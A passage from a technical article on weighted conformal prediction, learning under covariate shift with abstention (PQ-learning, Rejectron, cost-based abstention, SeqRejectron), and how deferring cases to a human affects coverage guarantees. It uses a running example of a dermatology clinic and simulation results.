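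### Rarity fades with more data, and absence does not

Ying and colleagues prove that as the calibration sample grows, the probability of a finite interval tends to 1 whenever Q puts no probability where P has none. Their lower bound on this probability is the product of two probabilities that both tend to 1 as n grows. The first is the probability that the new input's ratio is at most nα/(2 − 2α), half the usual cut-off. It tends to 1 because every input that occurs under Q has a finite ratio, which the cut-off eventually exceeds. The second is the probability that the average calibration weight is within 0.5 of its expected value of 1.

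In the limit, only true support mismatch sets off the alarm. Suppose 2% of the new patients are infants and the old clinic saw none, so their density ratio is infinite. If an infinite ratio takes all the weight, which is the natural convention, the alarm rate levels off at 2%. At that point the alarm gives no information beyond the density ratio, since anyone who knows the true ratio already knows where it is infinite.

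The speed of this decline depends on the size of the shift. A similar question arises in importance sampling, which reweights a sample from one distribution to represent another. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that accurate estimates need about exp(D) examples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log w(x) under the target distribution Q. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) restates the precise result. With exp(D + t) examples, the average relative error is at most e^(−t/4) plus twice the square root of the probability under Q that log w(x) exceeds D + t/2.

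The alarm depends on the same kind of probability, because it goes off when log w exceeds roughly log n − log((1 − α)/α). If log w is usually close to D, most new inputs set off the alarm until n reaches about exp(D) × (1 − α)/α, and few do once n is well above that. In the simulation by Ying and colleagues with the calibration curve centred on 6, D is 2. With a 90% target, half of new inputs would set off the alarm at about 66 examples (9 × 7.4) if the calibration weights averaged exactly 1.

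Small shifts in many features add up quickly. If 100 independent features each follow a bell curve and each shifts by half a standard deviation, D is 12.5, and at least half of new inputs would typically set off the alarm until the calibration sample reached about 2.4 million. This is true even if only one of the features is relevant to the answer. With photographs or text, using the true density ratio could therefore send almost every input to a person.

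### Blind spots that the true ratio leaves

Inputs that are equally rare under P and Q have a ratio of 1. With a 90% target, they set off the alarm only if there are fewer than nine calibration examples. Inputs outside both distributions have no defined ratio, and they can be given any value without affecting coverage. Two engineers could therefore both use a correct ratio and still disagree about whether such an input, for example a picture of the carpet, sets off the alarm.

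Ying and colleagues use an explicit rule for a related case, in which the calibration data come from several sources that do not overlap. They return the entire real line for any input outside all the sources, since nothing can be said about the answer there without assumptions about how inputs relate to answers. This safeguard is reasonable, but it is a separate check and requires the engineers to know where each source ends.

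The alarm also cannot detect changes in the relation between input and answer. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) defines the general weight as a ratio for the input and answer together, but the alarm uses only the input's part.

Suppose the clinic's mix of photographs stays the same, but a revised medical definition changes the correct answer for 30% of them. Every ratio is still 1, and with a reasonable number of calibration examples the alarm never goes off. Coverage could fall from 90% to 60%. No test that uses only inputs could detect the change, so the clinic would need some newly labelled photographs.

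### In what sense the signal is principled

The best argument for the alarm is that the full set is unavoidable. Li gives an exact condition for a rule to guarantee coverage under every weighted-exchangeable distribution with the given density ratios. Take any bag of n + 1 examples and treat each in turn as the new one. The examples whose true answers the rule covers must hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. (With a randomized rule, each example counts in proportion to its chance of being covered.)

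The clinic's blurred photograph has 34.6% of the weight, and the target is 80%. Covering all nine other photographs accounts for only 65.4%, so the rule must sometimes cover the blurred one too, whatever its true answer is. A rule that makes no random draws and ignores the order of the calibration examples must cover it every time, and only the all-inclusive set does so for every possible answer. The same reasoning applies whenever the test weight exceeds α. Any deterministic method with the same guarantee would therefore have to return the all-inclusive set for at least the same inputs as weighted conformal prediction does.

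That makes the alarm a principled sign that the calibration data cannot support this guarantee for this input. It is much less convincing as a general test of unfamiliarity. Li's condition depends on the total weight, regardless of whether that weight comes from similar examples, and the guarantee behind it holds only on average, so it can fail entirely for a small group.

An alarm from a large calibration sample, with a good density ratio, is a sound reason to think that an input belongs to the new conditions, but the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that the system's data included similar inputs. Engineers could refer cases to a human at a test-weight cut-off below α, and the false-alarm limit would still apply with that cut-off in place of α. But they would then have to choose the cut-off by hand, which the alarm was supposed to make unnecessary. To ensure at least nine examples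 of every kind of input, they would also have to define the kinds and count the examples of each.

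## What theory allows when the shift is unknown

The arguments so far apply only when the engineers know the true density ratio, and they usually don't. The clinic must infer the shift from labelled photographs from its old source and unlabelled ones from the new service. Some proofs show that, without further assumptions, a prediction set that meets its coverage guarantee must include nearly every possible answer for nearly every input. Others show that a system can make few mistakes on new inputs while rarely rejecting old ones, provided the true answers follow a simple enough rule.

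### Why a guarantee against every shift is nearly empty

Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, study guarantees for the rule built from a particular set of data. For example, we might want 95% confidence that the rule misses the true answer on at most 10% of new cases. Suppose a rule achieves this for every covariate shift in which Q puts no probability where P has none. They prove that, whatever the real distributions are, the rule's sets must contain almost any given number with probability at least 1 − 0.10 − 0.05, or 85%.

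Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, prove a related result for ordinary average coverage. If the answer can be any real number and the target is 90%, at least 90% of the sets must extend without limit in at least one direction, and the expected length of a set is infinite.

To see why, suppose that the software estimates the thickness of a melanoma from a photograph, and that tiny variations in brightness, too fine for anyone to notice, encode the true thickness. The old clinic receives photographs of melanomas of every thickness. The new service receives only photographs whose code stands for a thickness very close to 4 mm. This is ordinary covariate shift, because only the mix of photographs has changed, and each photograph still corresponds to the same thickness. To meet its guarantee, the software must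 include values near 4 mm at least 90% of the time.

But the software can't detect a well-scrambled code that never repeats from a finite sample. Its data look just like data from a world with no code, so it must include 4 mm just as often in that world. The same argument applies to 9 mm or any other thickness.

Both proofs make this rigorous with a theorem that Shah and Peters published in 2020. Covariate shift means that, once we know the input, the answer doesn't depend on whether the case is old or new. We can test this claim with any valid prediction set by looking up the true answer for a new case and rejecting the claim if the answer lies outside the set. If the claim is true, the test rejects it with probability at most α. Shah and Peters showed that, for continuous data, any test with this limit also detects any given violation with probability at most α. So even if every new answer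 were close to 4 mm regardless of the input, the set would have to contain the new answer with probability at least 1 − α. The software builds its sets without using any new answers, so the sets would be the same whatever those answers were.

Qiu and colleagues state that a similar result holds for discrete answers. If it takes the same form, then with a 90% target and three possible diagnoses, each diagnosis would appear in at least 90% of the sets, and at least 70% of the sets would contain all three.

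This doesn't contradict the coverage theorem for weighted conformal prediction, which requires the true density ratio. If some photographs contained a hidden code, that ratio would be enormous on them. According to Yang and colleagues, complete knowledge of how answers depend on inputs would also be enough for coverage.

An all-inclusive set amounts to abstaining, so these results also limit how useful it can be as a signal. They hold even when nothing has shifted. A rule valid against every unknown shift would have to give unbounded sets to at least 90% of the clinic's old patients as well as its new ones, so those sets could not single out unfamiliar photographs.

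Weighted conformal prediction with an estimated ratio returns many finite sets, so it can't have this guarantee. The proof that all-inclusive sets are unavoidable applies only if the ratio is right, so the method's alarm loses part of its justification. The limit on false alarms still holds, because it applies to any weights fitted to separate data.

### Guarantees that hold only in the limit

Both groups therefore aim for coverage that approaches the target as the samples grow. Their methods estimate the density ratio and, for each input, the chance that the prediction set at a given threshold would miss the true answer.

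Qiu and colleagues get the ratio from a classifier that they train to tell old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input x probability g(x) of being old, and old inputs make up a share γ of the pooled data, the ratio is

w(x) = (1 − g(x))/g(x) × γ/(1 − γ).

If there are equal numbers of old and new photographs, a blurred photograph at the clinic has a 1/6 probability of being old, so the ratio of new to old blurred photographs is 5.

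To estimate how often a threshold would miss on new inputs, the engineers first average the predicted miss rates over those inputs. They then correct this estimate using the old cases, where they know the answers, by adding the average gap between actual and predicted misses, weighted by the density ratio. The correction averages zero if the predictions are right, even when the ratio is wrong, and it cancels the errors in the predictions if the ratio is right. Statisticians call this double robustness. Yang and colleagues bound the bias by the product of the two estimation errors, so two errors of 0.1 contribute at most about 0.01.

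The method of Qiu and colleagues puts an upper confidence limit on the miss rate at each threshold. It therefore usually meets its target, but with somewhat larger sets than the method of Yang and colleagues, whose true miss rate may often exceed the target by a little.

Convergence can be slow. Qiu and colleagues' bound on the shortfall in confidence is typically of order n^(1/4) times the square root of the product of the two estimators' error rates. If both errors shrink like n^(−1/3), the bound shrinks like n^(−1/12), and halving it requires about 4,000 times as much data.

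More importantly for deferral, both methods use one threshold for all new inputs, so neither can flag individual ones. Both also assume that Q puts no probability where P has none, and Qiu and colleagues assume that the ratio never exceeds some fixed bound. These assumptions exclude the infants the old clinic never saw, for whom an alarm would be most useful.

### Few errors on new inputs, few rejections of old ones

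*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) allows Q to be anything, even if it has no overlap with P. In exchange, it assumes that there are only two possible answers, such as "melanoma" and "not melanoma", that each input has exactly one correct answer, and that the function giving this answer belongs to a class the engineers know in advance.

The class must have a finite VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have d = 2 because they can label any two points in all four ways, but they can't make the outer two of three points positive and the middle one negative. A finite d rules out a class flexible enough to contain every hidden code.

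The system receives n labelled inputs from P and n unlabelled inputs from Q. It returns a classifier and a rule for which inputs to accept. The goal, which Goldwasser and colleagues call PQ-learning, has two parts:

- The probability that a new input is accepted and misclassified is at most ε.
- The probability that the system rejects an old input is at most ε.

The limit applies to rejections of old inputs because no method can promise to reject few new ones. If all the new inputs are unlike the old ones, rejecting all of them may be the right decision. Theory can still relate the two rates. The rejection rate on new inputs exceeds the rate on old ones by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the share of probability one would have to move to turn P into Q. At the clinic this distance is 0.4, because blurred photographs rose from 10% to 50%. The rate on new inputs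 is also at most the rate on old ones times the largest ratio, which is a useful bound when that ratio is moderate. No photograph at the clinic has a ratio above 5, so a system that rejects 1% of old photographs rejects at most 5% of new ones.

The alarm's limit on false alarms corresponds to the second part of PQ-learning. Nothing proved about the alarm corresponds to the first.

Rejectron, the algorithm of Goldwasser and colleagues, first trains a classifier on the labelled data. It then searches the class for another function that agrees with the classifier on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the new inputs, counting only those not yet rejected. If it finds one, it rejects all inputs on which the two disagree and searches again. Each round removes more than a share ε of the new inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds.

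When the search ends, the classifier is wrong on at most a share ε of the new sample's accepted inputs. If it were wrong on more, the search would have continued, because the true function also agrees with every training label and would be the kind of rival the search looks for. Rejectron rarely rejects other inputs from the training source because it never rejects a training example and its rejection rule is simple enough to generalize.

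Suppose melanoma corresponds to an interval of some measurement. The positive training examples run from 3 to 6, and the nearest negative ones are at 2 and 7. The data don't determine the label between 2 and 3 or between 6 and 7, so the system may need to reject inputs there. An input at 100 is far from all the training data, but every interval that fits the data excludes it, so the system accepts it as negative. The alarm, which ignores the model and the labels, could well go off. If melanoma does correspond to a single interval, deferring this input would waste the dermatologist's time. But if there is a second range of melanomas around 100, Rejectron misclassifies them without warning.

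The guarantee also needs a lot of data. With d = 10, 100,000 examples of each kind and 95% confidence, the theorem limits rejections of old inputs to about 10% and errors on new ones to about 20%. With a million examples of each kind, the limits fall to 3.4% and 6.8%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes, no method can bring the sum of the two rates below the order of √(d/n), even with unlimited unlabelled data. Without shift, ordinary learning has error of order d/n, up to logarithmic factors.

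Label noise weakens the best possible guarantee. If the best function in the class has an error rate of η on both old and new cases, no method can guarantee that errors and rejections together stay below the order of √η. For η = 1%, that is on the order of 10%.

### Putting a price on abstention

PQ-learning limits errors and rejections separately. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) combines them into a single loss, with a penalty of 1 for a mistake and a smaller fixed penalty, c, for abstaining. Kalai and Kanade write c as α, but it is unrelated to the α of a prediction set. At the clinic, where a wrong diagnosis costs $500 and a dermatologist's look costs $50, c is 0.1.

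The min-max rule can be applied without knowing P or Q. It takes a batch of new inputs and considers every function in the class that fits the training labels. For each possible pattern of abstentions, it computes the highest cost under any of these functions, then chooses the pattern for which that cost is lowest. The true function is one of the candidates, so the actual cost can't exceed this worst case.

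The bound on its cost uses a measure of how far Q exceeds k times P:

D_k = the sum over all inputs x of max(Q(x) − k·P(x), 0).

For k = 1, this is the total variation distance. At the clinic, D₁ is 0.4 and D₂ is 0.3, while D₅ is 0 because no kind of photograph is more than five times as common as before. For two possible answers without noise, Kalai and Kanade prove that the expected cost per new input is at most

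c·D_k + k·2d·log₂(3n)/n

for every k of at least 1, and so for the best k.

The two terms can be understood through a hypothetical system that knows both distributions. When an input's density ratio w(x) is above k, this system abstains with probability 1 − k/w(x). It abstains on a share D_k of new inputs, and each abstention adds c to its loss. No kind of input it keeps is more than k times as common as it was under P, so errors are at most k times as frequent as on old inputs. The min-max rule does about as well without knowing the ratio. In Li's randomized prediction sets, an input with a test weight p above α can similarly produce an infinite threshold with probability 1 − α/p.

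The best k depends on how much data the clinic has. If d = 10 and c = 0.1, the bound with 10,000 training photographs is lowest at k = 1, where the imaginary system refers 40% of new patients and the cost is at most about $35 per patient. With 100,000 photographs, it is lowest at k = 5, where the system refers nobody and the cost is at most about $9 per patient. Referring everyone would cost $50 per patient.

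Kalai and Kanade penalize abstentions instead of limiting how often the system rejects inputs from the training distribution. This avoids the square root in the lower bound for PQ-learning and keeps the faster d/n rate. However, their bound applies to total loss and doesn't separately limit how often the system refers patients from the training population.

### A cutoff from costs and a cutoff from coverage

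Kalai and Kanade call the region where Q(x)/P(x) is large a "known unknown" when P and Q are known. The alarm goes off in a region of the same form, where the ratio exceeds α/(1 − α) times the total calibration weight, but its cutoff differs from theirs.

In the cost bound, let b be the limit on the error rate for old inputs. Per unit of k, a slight increase reduces the cost of abstaining by c times the share of old inputs with ratios above k, and raises the possible cost of errors by b. At the best cutoff, a share b/c of old inputs therefore have ratios above k. If the cost of asking falls or the model becomes less reliable, this cutoff falls and the system asks more often, whereas the alarm's cutoff stays the same.

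An example from Wang and Goel shows how far apart the two cutoffs can be. Old inputs x are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the density ratio is 1/(2√x), which grows without limit as x approaches 0. Let b be 0.1%, which requires about 400,000 training examples when d = 10. A mistake costs $500.

| Fee for asking | Best cutoff for the ratio | New inputs referred |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 1.6 | 16% |
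| $50 | 5 | 5% |
| $200 | 10 | 2.5% |

With 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the alarm refers an input to a human when its ratio exceeds about 111, regardless of what asking costs. This happens for about 0.45% of new inputs. A model can have an error rate of 0.1% on old inputs and 10% on a group whose ratio is 100, if that group contains all of the model's errors. When asking costs $50 and a mistake costs $500, asking about this group would break even, but the group doesn't trigger the alarm because its ratio is below the cutoff.

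More data widens the gap between the two cutoffs. If the training and calibration samples were both a hundred times larger, the alarm's cutoff would rise to about 11,000, while the cost-based cutoff at a $50 fee would rise only to about 43.

A weakness of the cost-based cutoff is that, unlike the alarm, it needs an assumption about the class of true functions, which is used to set b. If the clinic chooses the wrong class, the cutoff may look precise and still be wrong.

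### Making the filters fast enough to use

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the best-fitting function even when the labels are noisy, which can take impractically long even for quite simple classes. Kalai and Kanade (2021) reduce this requirement to learning with one-sided noise in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, and prove that PQ-learning requires at least this. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, separates the inputs that the model labels positive from those it labels negative. Within each group, it trains classifiers to recognize inputs that clearly come from Q, and rejects those inputs. This still takes too long for some basic classes, so later work also makes assumptions about the training inputs. Goel, Shetty and colleagues (2024) gave the first efficient PQ-learning algorithms for several classes in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate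 Shift*, assuming that the training inputs follow a standard distribution, such as a multidimensional bell curve.

*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) extends this to more classes. The algorithm first fits a classifier to the training data. It then looks for a polynomial in the input features whose product with the classifier's output has a much larger average on new inputs than on old ones. (Averages of this kind are called Chow parameters.) Such a polynomial takes unusually large values in a region where new inputs are far more common than old ones. The algorithm rejects that region and repeats the search. It does the same for the opposite of the classifier's output. In effect, it finds regions with high density ratios without estimating the ratio at each point.

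The improvement is large for rules made of several alternatives, such as "large and dark, or asymmetric and bleeding". The exponent of d in the running time falls from roughly √s to the order of (log s)², where d is now the number of yes-or-no features and s is the size of the rule.

The method requires training inputs from a known, well-behaved distribution, such as independent fair coin flips, and a class of functions that low-degree polynomials can approximate closely from above and below. Clinic photographs are unlikely to meet the first condition. The error bound is also sensitive to noise in the training labels, because it divides the training error by the permitted rejection rate. Suppose the best function for the training data errs on 0.5% of them, and so does the function that does best on old and new data together. With a permitted rejection rate of 5%, these errors alone add (0.005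 + 0.005)/0.05, or 20 percentage points, to the bound on new inputs.

### Stopping in the middle of a task

A robot or a self-driving car makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects what it encounters next. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) adapts PQ-learning to agents that learn by imitating an expert. The agent has complete demonstrations from the training environment, but from the new environment it has only records of the situations the expert passed through, without the expert's actions. Dashcam footage from another city, for example, shows where cars went but not how the drivers steered.

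For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the SeqRejectron algorithm starts with all policies that match every demonstration. It chooses one for the agent to follow and a small set of others as validators. The agent continues as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. The algorithm aims for the agent to stop rarely in the training environment and, in the new one, to perform nearly as well as the expert until it stops.

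The expert's policy is in the pool of policies that match the demonstrations, but the algorithm can't tell which one it is. The proof that a few validators are enough uses the same symmetry as conformal prediction. If we draw 20 policies at random from this pool and call one the challenger and the other 19 validators, then along any recorded route, the challenger has at most a 1/20 chance of disagreeing with the agent before any of the 19 validators does. A result from game theory then guarantees that some way of drawing validators works against every policy in the pool, including the expert's.

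For a fixed class of policies, the number of demonstrations needed doesn't grow with the length of the task, as long as the total loss over a run stays bounded. But with a million candidate policies, 95% confidence and a tolerance of 0.1 for late stops, the theorem still requires about 78,000 demonstrations to keep the stopping rate in training below 5%.

If the expert sometimes acts at random, a single disagreement means little, so the algorithm adds up the differences between the policies' action probabilities and stops when the total passes a threshold. For this case, Goel and colleagues also bound how much worse the whole run can be when the expert takes over at the stopping point than when the expert acts alone from the start. This matters because handing over control is of little use if the agent has already put the car in a position no driver could recover from.

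They tested the approach on a simulated lunar lander, which learned in still air and then flew in wind with a stronger initial push. Each of 20 trials used 30 labelled and 30 unlabelled flights. As the threshold rose, handovers soon became rare in still air but declined much more slowly in wind, so a suitable threshold separated the two conditions well. But the researchers selected the validators with a faster heuristic that the theorem doesn't cover, and someone still has to choose the threshold.

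The main theorems also assume that the expert's policy belongs to the class the agent searches, and that the same expert produced both sets of records. For experts who don't act at random, Goel and colleagues relax both assumptions, but the bounds become looser. If the best policy in the class differs from the expert on 1% of runs, the bounds on stopping and on extra cost include a term of about the square root of 1%, or 10%.

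### Could prediction sets abstain in the same way?

Wang and Goel propose, as future work, splitting inputs into a group with almost exact coverage and a remainder that is rare under P. This would bring conformal prediction closer to PQ-learning. Their current method caps the density ratio at k, which leaves out a share of Q exactly equal to D_k, and compensates by raising the coverage target for every input. In the example with ratio 1/(2√x), a cap of 5 leaves out 5% of Q, so a 90% target rises to about 95%. Kalai and Kanade's imaginary system would instead abstain on 5% of new inputs, all with ratios above 5.

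Wang and Goel already assume that the true density ratio belongs to a known class of limited complexity. This assumption excludes hidden codes by restricting how the inputs can shift, whereas PQ-learning excludes them by restricting how answers can depend on inputs. Any division of the inputs with guaranteed coverage would need one of these two kinds of assumption. Otherwise, the results of Qiu, Yang and their colleagues imply that it would have to reject nearly all inputs, even when nothing had shifted.

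## How often the system errs on the cases it keeps

An all-inclusive set always contains the true answer, so every alarm counts as a success under the coverage theorem. The clinic sends patients who trigger an alarm to the dermatologist and acts on the software's answer for everyone else. Among the patients it keeps, the error rate can be well above α.

### All the errors fall on the kept cases

Let s be the share of new inputs on which the alarm is silent. Ying and colleagues split coverage into two parts:

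overall coverage = (1 − s) + s × (coverage on kept cases).

The theorem says that the left side is at least 1 − α. Rearranging gives

coverage on kept cases ≥ 1 − α/s.

Suppose α is 0.1 and the software defers 30% of patients. The theorem allows it to miss the true answer for 10 patients in every 100. None of the 30 deferred patients can be among those 10, so all the misses may fall on the other 70. The error rate for those 70 could then be 14.3%, so the guarantee for them is only 85.7%.

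| Share deferred | Guarantee on kept cases, 90% target | Guarantee on kept cases, 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| 30% | 85.7% | 92.9% |
| 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 80% | 50% | 75% |
| 90% | none | 50% |

These figures are lower limits, and actual coverage may be higher. But Ying and colleagues also prove an upper limit, which shows that the loss can be real. If the squared density ratio has a finite average under P, then for some constant C,

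coverage on kept cases ≤ 1 − (α/s) × (1 − C/(α√n)).

An earlier result shows that overall coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most C/√n. With enough data, the software therefore makes nearly as many errors as the theorem allows. All of them fall on the cases it keeps, so the error rate on those cases is higher than the overall rate. For a fixed shift, however, the share of deferred cases also shrinks as n grows, so this difference eventually disappears.

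Coverage on the kept cases is below the 1 − α target whenever overall coverage is below 1 − α plus α times the deferred share. With a 90% target and 30% of cases deferred, that threshold is 93%. At 92% overall coverage, the system covers only 88.6% of the cases it keeps, though an engineer who measures only overall coverage might think it was exceeding its target.

### Why the threshold can be too low

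The method sets its threshold for the whole mix of new inputs, including those the clinic then refers. If the referred inputs are the easy ones, the remaining mix is harder than the whole.

We can calculate the effect exactly for the clinic, with its nine calibration photographs, its 80% target and its shift from 10% to 50% blurred photographs. A new blurred photograph sets off the alarm unless the calibration sample contains at least four blurred ones, which happens less than 1% of the time. A new sharp photograph never does. The clinic therefore refers almost every blurred photograph and keeps the sharp ones, about half of the total, for which the bound guarantees only 60% coverage. Averaged over all possible calibration samples, the actual figure depends on how well the model handles blurred photographs:

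| Scores of blurred photographs | Coverage on sharp photographs | Overall coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Always lower than those of sharp ones | 64% | 82% |
| Same distribution as those of sharp ones | 75% | 88% |
| Always higher than those of sharp ones | 92% | 96% |

In the first row, each blurred calibration photograph lowers the threshold because it has a low score and nine times the weight of a sharp one. If the sample contains two blurred photographs, the threshold is the third smallest of the seven sharp scores, which covers only three in eight new sharp photographs.

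The second row is more surprising because coverage falls short of 80% even though the model is equally good on both kinds of photograph. This happens because one or two heavily weighted examples largely determine the threshold, and their scores may happen to be low.

The third row is probably the most common in practice, since models tend to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. Deferral then removes the hard cases, and coverage on the rest exceeds the target. But the alarm doesn't depend on the scores, so the clinic can't use it to determine which row applies.

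### The simulation

Ying and colleagues showed the loss in their simulation with a single numeric input x. The new inputs were centred on 0 and the calibration inputs on μ, which ranged from 0 to 6. The true answer was an S-shaped function of x plus a little noise. The prediction model was trained on 100 separate examples spread between −20 and 20, and the score was the distance between its prediction and the true answer. They aimed for 90% coverage with 10, 50 and 100 calibration examples, and ran 10,000 repetitions.

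Overall coverage stays above 90% for every sample size and every value of μ plotted. The share of finite intervals falls as μ grows and the two distributions separate. Coverage among the finite intervals also falls, to below 90%, and it falls further for smaller samples.

One point is easy to check by hand. At μ = 6, with 100 calibration inputs whose weights average 1, the alarm goes off for the 42% of new inputs below about −0.6. The software keeps the other 58%, and the bound guarantees them 1 − 0.1/0.58, or 83%. The same calculation for other sample sizes gives:

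| Calibration examples | Alarm for x below | Share deferred | Guarantee on kept cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.8 | 83% | 42% |
| 50 | 0.4 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | −0.6 | 42% | 83% |
| 1,000 | −4.1 | 9% | 89% |

Ying and colleagues also tried a less accurate model, trained on noisier data. In a variant where the calibration inputs were centred on 0 but less spread out than the new ones, this model had noticeably higher coverage on its finite intervals, because its larger errors on the calibration data had made the intervals longer. Good coverage on the kept cases is therefore evidence of a good model only if the intervals are also short enough to be useful.

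### Adding a perfect human

If the dermatologist is always right, the software and dermatologist together still meet the clinic's target: at least 90% of patients get either a correct diagnosis or a prediction set that contains it. An all-inclusive set always contains the right diagnosis, so replacing it with the dermatologist's correct answer leaves the number of misses unchanged.

The combined figure can be misleading because it counts referrals to the dermatologist as successes for the software, while all the errors affect patients whom no doctor sees. A clinic that referred 90% of its patients and was wrong about all the rest would still meet a 90% target.

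The combined guarantee also gets weaker if the dermatologist makes mistakes. An all-inclusive set always contains the right answer, so the theorem's error bound doesn't include any mistakes she makes on referred patients. If she is wrong about 15% of the patients referred to her, and the clinic refers 30%, the guarantee falls by 4.5 percentage points, to 85.5%.

### What happens on real data

Tests on engineering data gave better results than the worst case. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven datasets with a 95% target. Only weighted conformal prediction could abstain, which it did by returning an infinite interval.

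The researchers first tested moderate shifts, in which old and new inputs still overlapped. On four datasets, the method abstained on at most 1% of points and covered 94% to 97% of the rest. On the other three, it abstained far more often. The guarantees in this table assume exact density ratios, but the researchers used estimates.

| Dataset | Share deferred | Guarantee on kept cases | Measured coverage on kept cases |
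|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 26% | 93% | 95% |
| Heating load of buildings | 54% | 89% | 94% |
| Yacht resistance | 76% | 79% | 90% |

Coverage falls as deferral rises, but much less than the bound allows. On six of the datasets, the researchers also ran the same model without weights. The unweighted version covered 91% of points on average and 83% in the worst subgroup, compared with 95% and 92% for the weighted version. The comparison somewhat favours the weighted version, because its figures leave out the points it deferred.

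On five datasets with severe shifts, the new inputs lay entirely outside the range of the old ones, so no theorem applied. The method rightly abstained on 98% of points on average, but the few answers it gave were not always reliable. When the calibration data contained only concrete up to 28 days old, the method answered 3% of questions about older concrete, and its intervals contained the true value 67% of the time. The 67% is imprecise because it comes from about eight points in each of five runs. When predicting a power plant's output in hotter weather than the model had seen, the method answered 5% of questions, about 100 per run, and its intervals contained the true value 93% of the time.

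### Asking for a stricter target

One remedy is to lower α until α/s is acceptable. If the software keeps half of the cases, the clinic would need α = 0.05 to guarantee 90% coverage on them. But a lower α also makes the alarm go off more often, which reduces s, so the clinic has to find an α that keeps α/s acceptable even with the smaller s.

In the simulation with μ = 6 and 100 examples, that value of α is about 0.037. At this setting, the software defers 63% of new inputs instead of 42%, and its remaining intervals are wider because they are built for 96% coverage. With only ten examples, no value of α works. The best possible guarantee on the kept cases is about 47%, since lowering α further reduces the kept share just as fast.

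### Fixing the deferred region in advance

A better remedy is to decide which inputs to refer before looking at the calibration data. Let A be the region the clinic keeps, and Q(A) the share of new inputs that fall there. The kept inputs follow Q restricted to A, whose density ratio to the calibration distribution is w(x)/Q(A) inside A and zero outside.

The theorem of Tibshirani and colleagues holds for any new distribution with a known density ratio, including this one. The constant Q(A) cancels when we convert the ratios into shares of the total weight, so the engineers only have to set the weights outside A to zero and run the usual method. Coverage is then at least 1 − α on the inputs in A, however many cases the clinic refers. Li's convention of returning every answer for zero-weight inputs lets the same program mark the referred cases.

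The system errs on at most a share α of the kept cases, instead of a share α of all cases. If it refers 30% of patients and targets 90% coverage, at most 7 patients in 100 get a set that misses the true outcome, so overall coverage is at least 93%. Ying and colleagues reach the same overall coverage for calibration sources that don't overlap, when the software returns the entire real line for cases outside them.

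The region A can depend on the density ratio, for example by including every input whose ratio is below 10, as long as the engineers choose the cut-off and estimate the ratio without using the calibration examples. The alarm doesn't meet this condition because its cut-off depends on the weights of those examples.

However, the clinic must choose A by hand, and a poor choice brings the original problem back. Setting the weights outside A to zero reduces the total weight, so the alarm can now go off inside A. Suppose the clinic in the simulation decides in advance to refer every x below −0.6, the same inputs that the alarm would have deferred. This removes about 42% of the calibration weight, and the alarm then goes off for every kept input up to about 0.2. Those inputs make up 19% of the kept ones, and their infinite intervals again count as successes.

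To avoid this, the clinic must move the boundary up to about 0.8, where the remaining weight is just enough to prevent the alarm from going off anywhere in A. It then refers 60% of new inputs and has the 90% guarantee on the rest. That is slightly fewer referrals than under the stricter target, and the intervals need only 90% coverage. The total weight varies between real samples, so a cautious engineer would set the boundary a little higher.

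The selective method of Laghuvarapu and colleagues uses the data to choose the region. It gives each new molecule a selection weight between 0 and 1, and adjusts these weights and the calibration weights together until the two weighted samples match as closely as possible. It then drops the molecules with low selection weights and recomputes the calibration weights for the rest.

The researchers tested it on five datasets, using the 15% of molecules farthest from the centre of each dataset as new inputs. They measured the average gap between actual and target coverage, for targets from 50% to 90%. Selecting half the molecules reduced this gap from 8.7 to 1.3 percentage points on an HIV dataset and from 5.3 to 1.5 on a toxicity dataset. On a dataset about whether drugs can enter the brain, it reduced the gap only from 32 points to 21, so the method can leave half the molecules unanswered and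 still have coverage far from the target on the other half. The coverage guarantee is also only asymptotic, because the method estimates the weights without knowing the true density ratio.

### Using several sources of data

The clinic could also reduce the number of alarms by finding more suitable calibration data. Ying and colleagues study two ways of combining data from different sources, such as several hospitals with different patients.

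To pool the examples, the engineers put them all into one sample and treat them as draws from a mixture of the sources. They then use the ratio of the new inputs' density to the mixture's density. If one hospital sees mostly young patients and another mostly old ones, the mixture covers both groups.

Selective Bonferroni keeps the sources separate. It first uses unlabelled inputs to pick a few sources that together give finite intervals for as many new inputs as possible. It then builds an interval from each of the k chosen sources, with a permitted error of α/k, and keeps only the answers that all k intervals contain. Each interval excludes the true answer with probability at most α/k, so the probability that any of them excludes it is at most α. The result is finite if any one of the intervals is.

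Both methods were tested on two sources centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1 and 100 examples. The new inputs were centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 3, and the target was 90%. A third method took the shorter of the two intervals.

| Method | Finite intervals | Coverage on finite intervals | Average length of finite intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| First source alone | 41% | 87.5% | 0.37 |
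| Second source alone | 40% | 86.9% | 0.34 |
| Pooling | 88% | 89.8% | 0.37 |
| Selective Bonferroni | 71% | 92.9% | 0.42 |
| Shorter interval | 81% | 87.2% | 0.36 |

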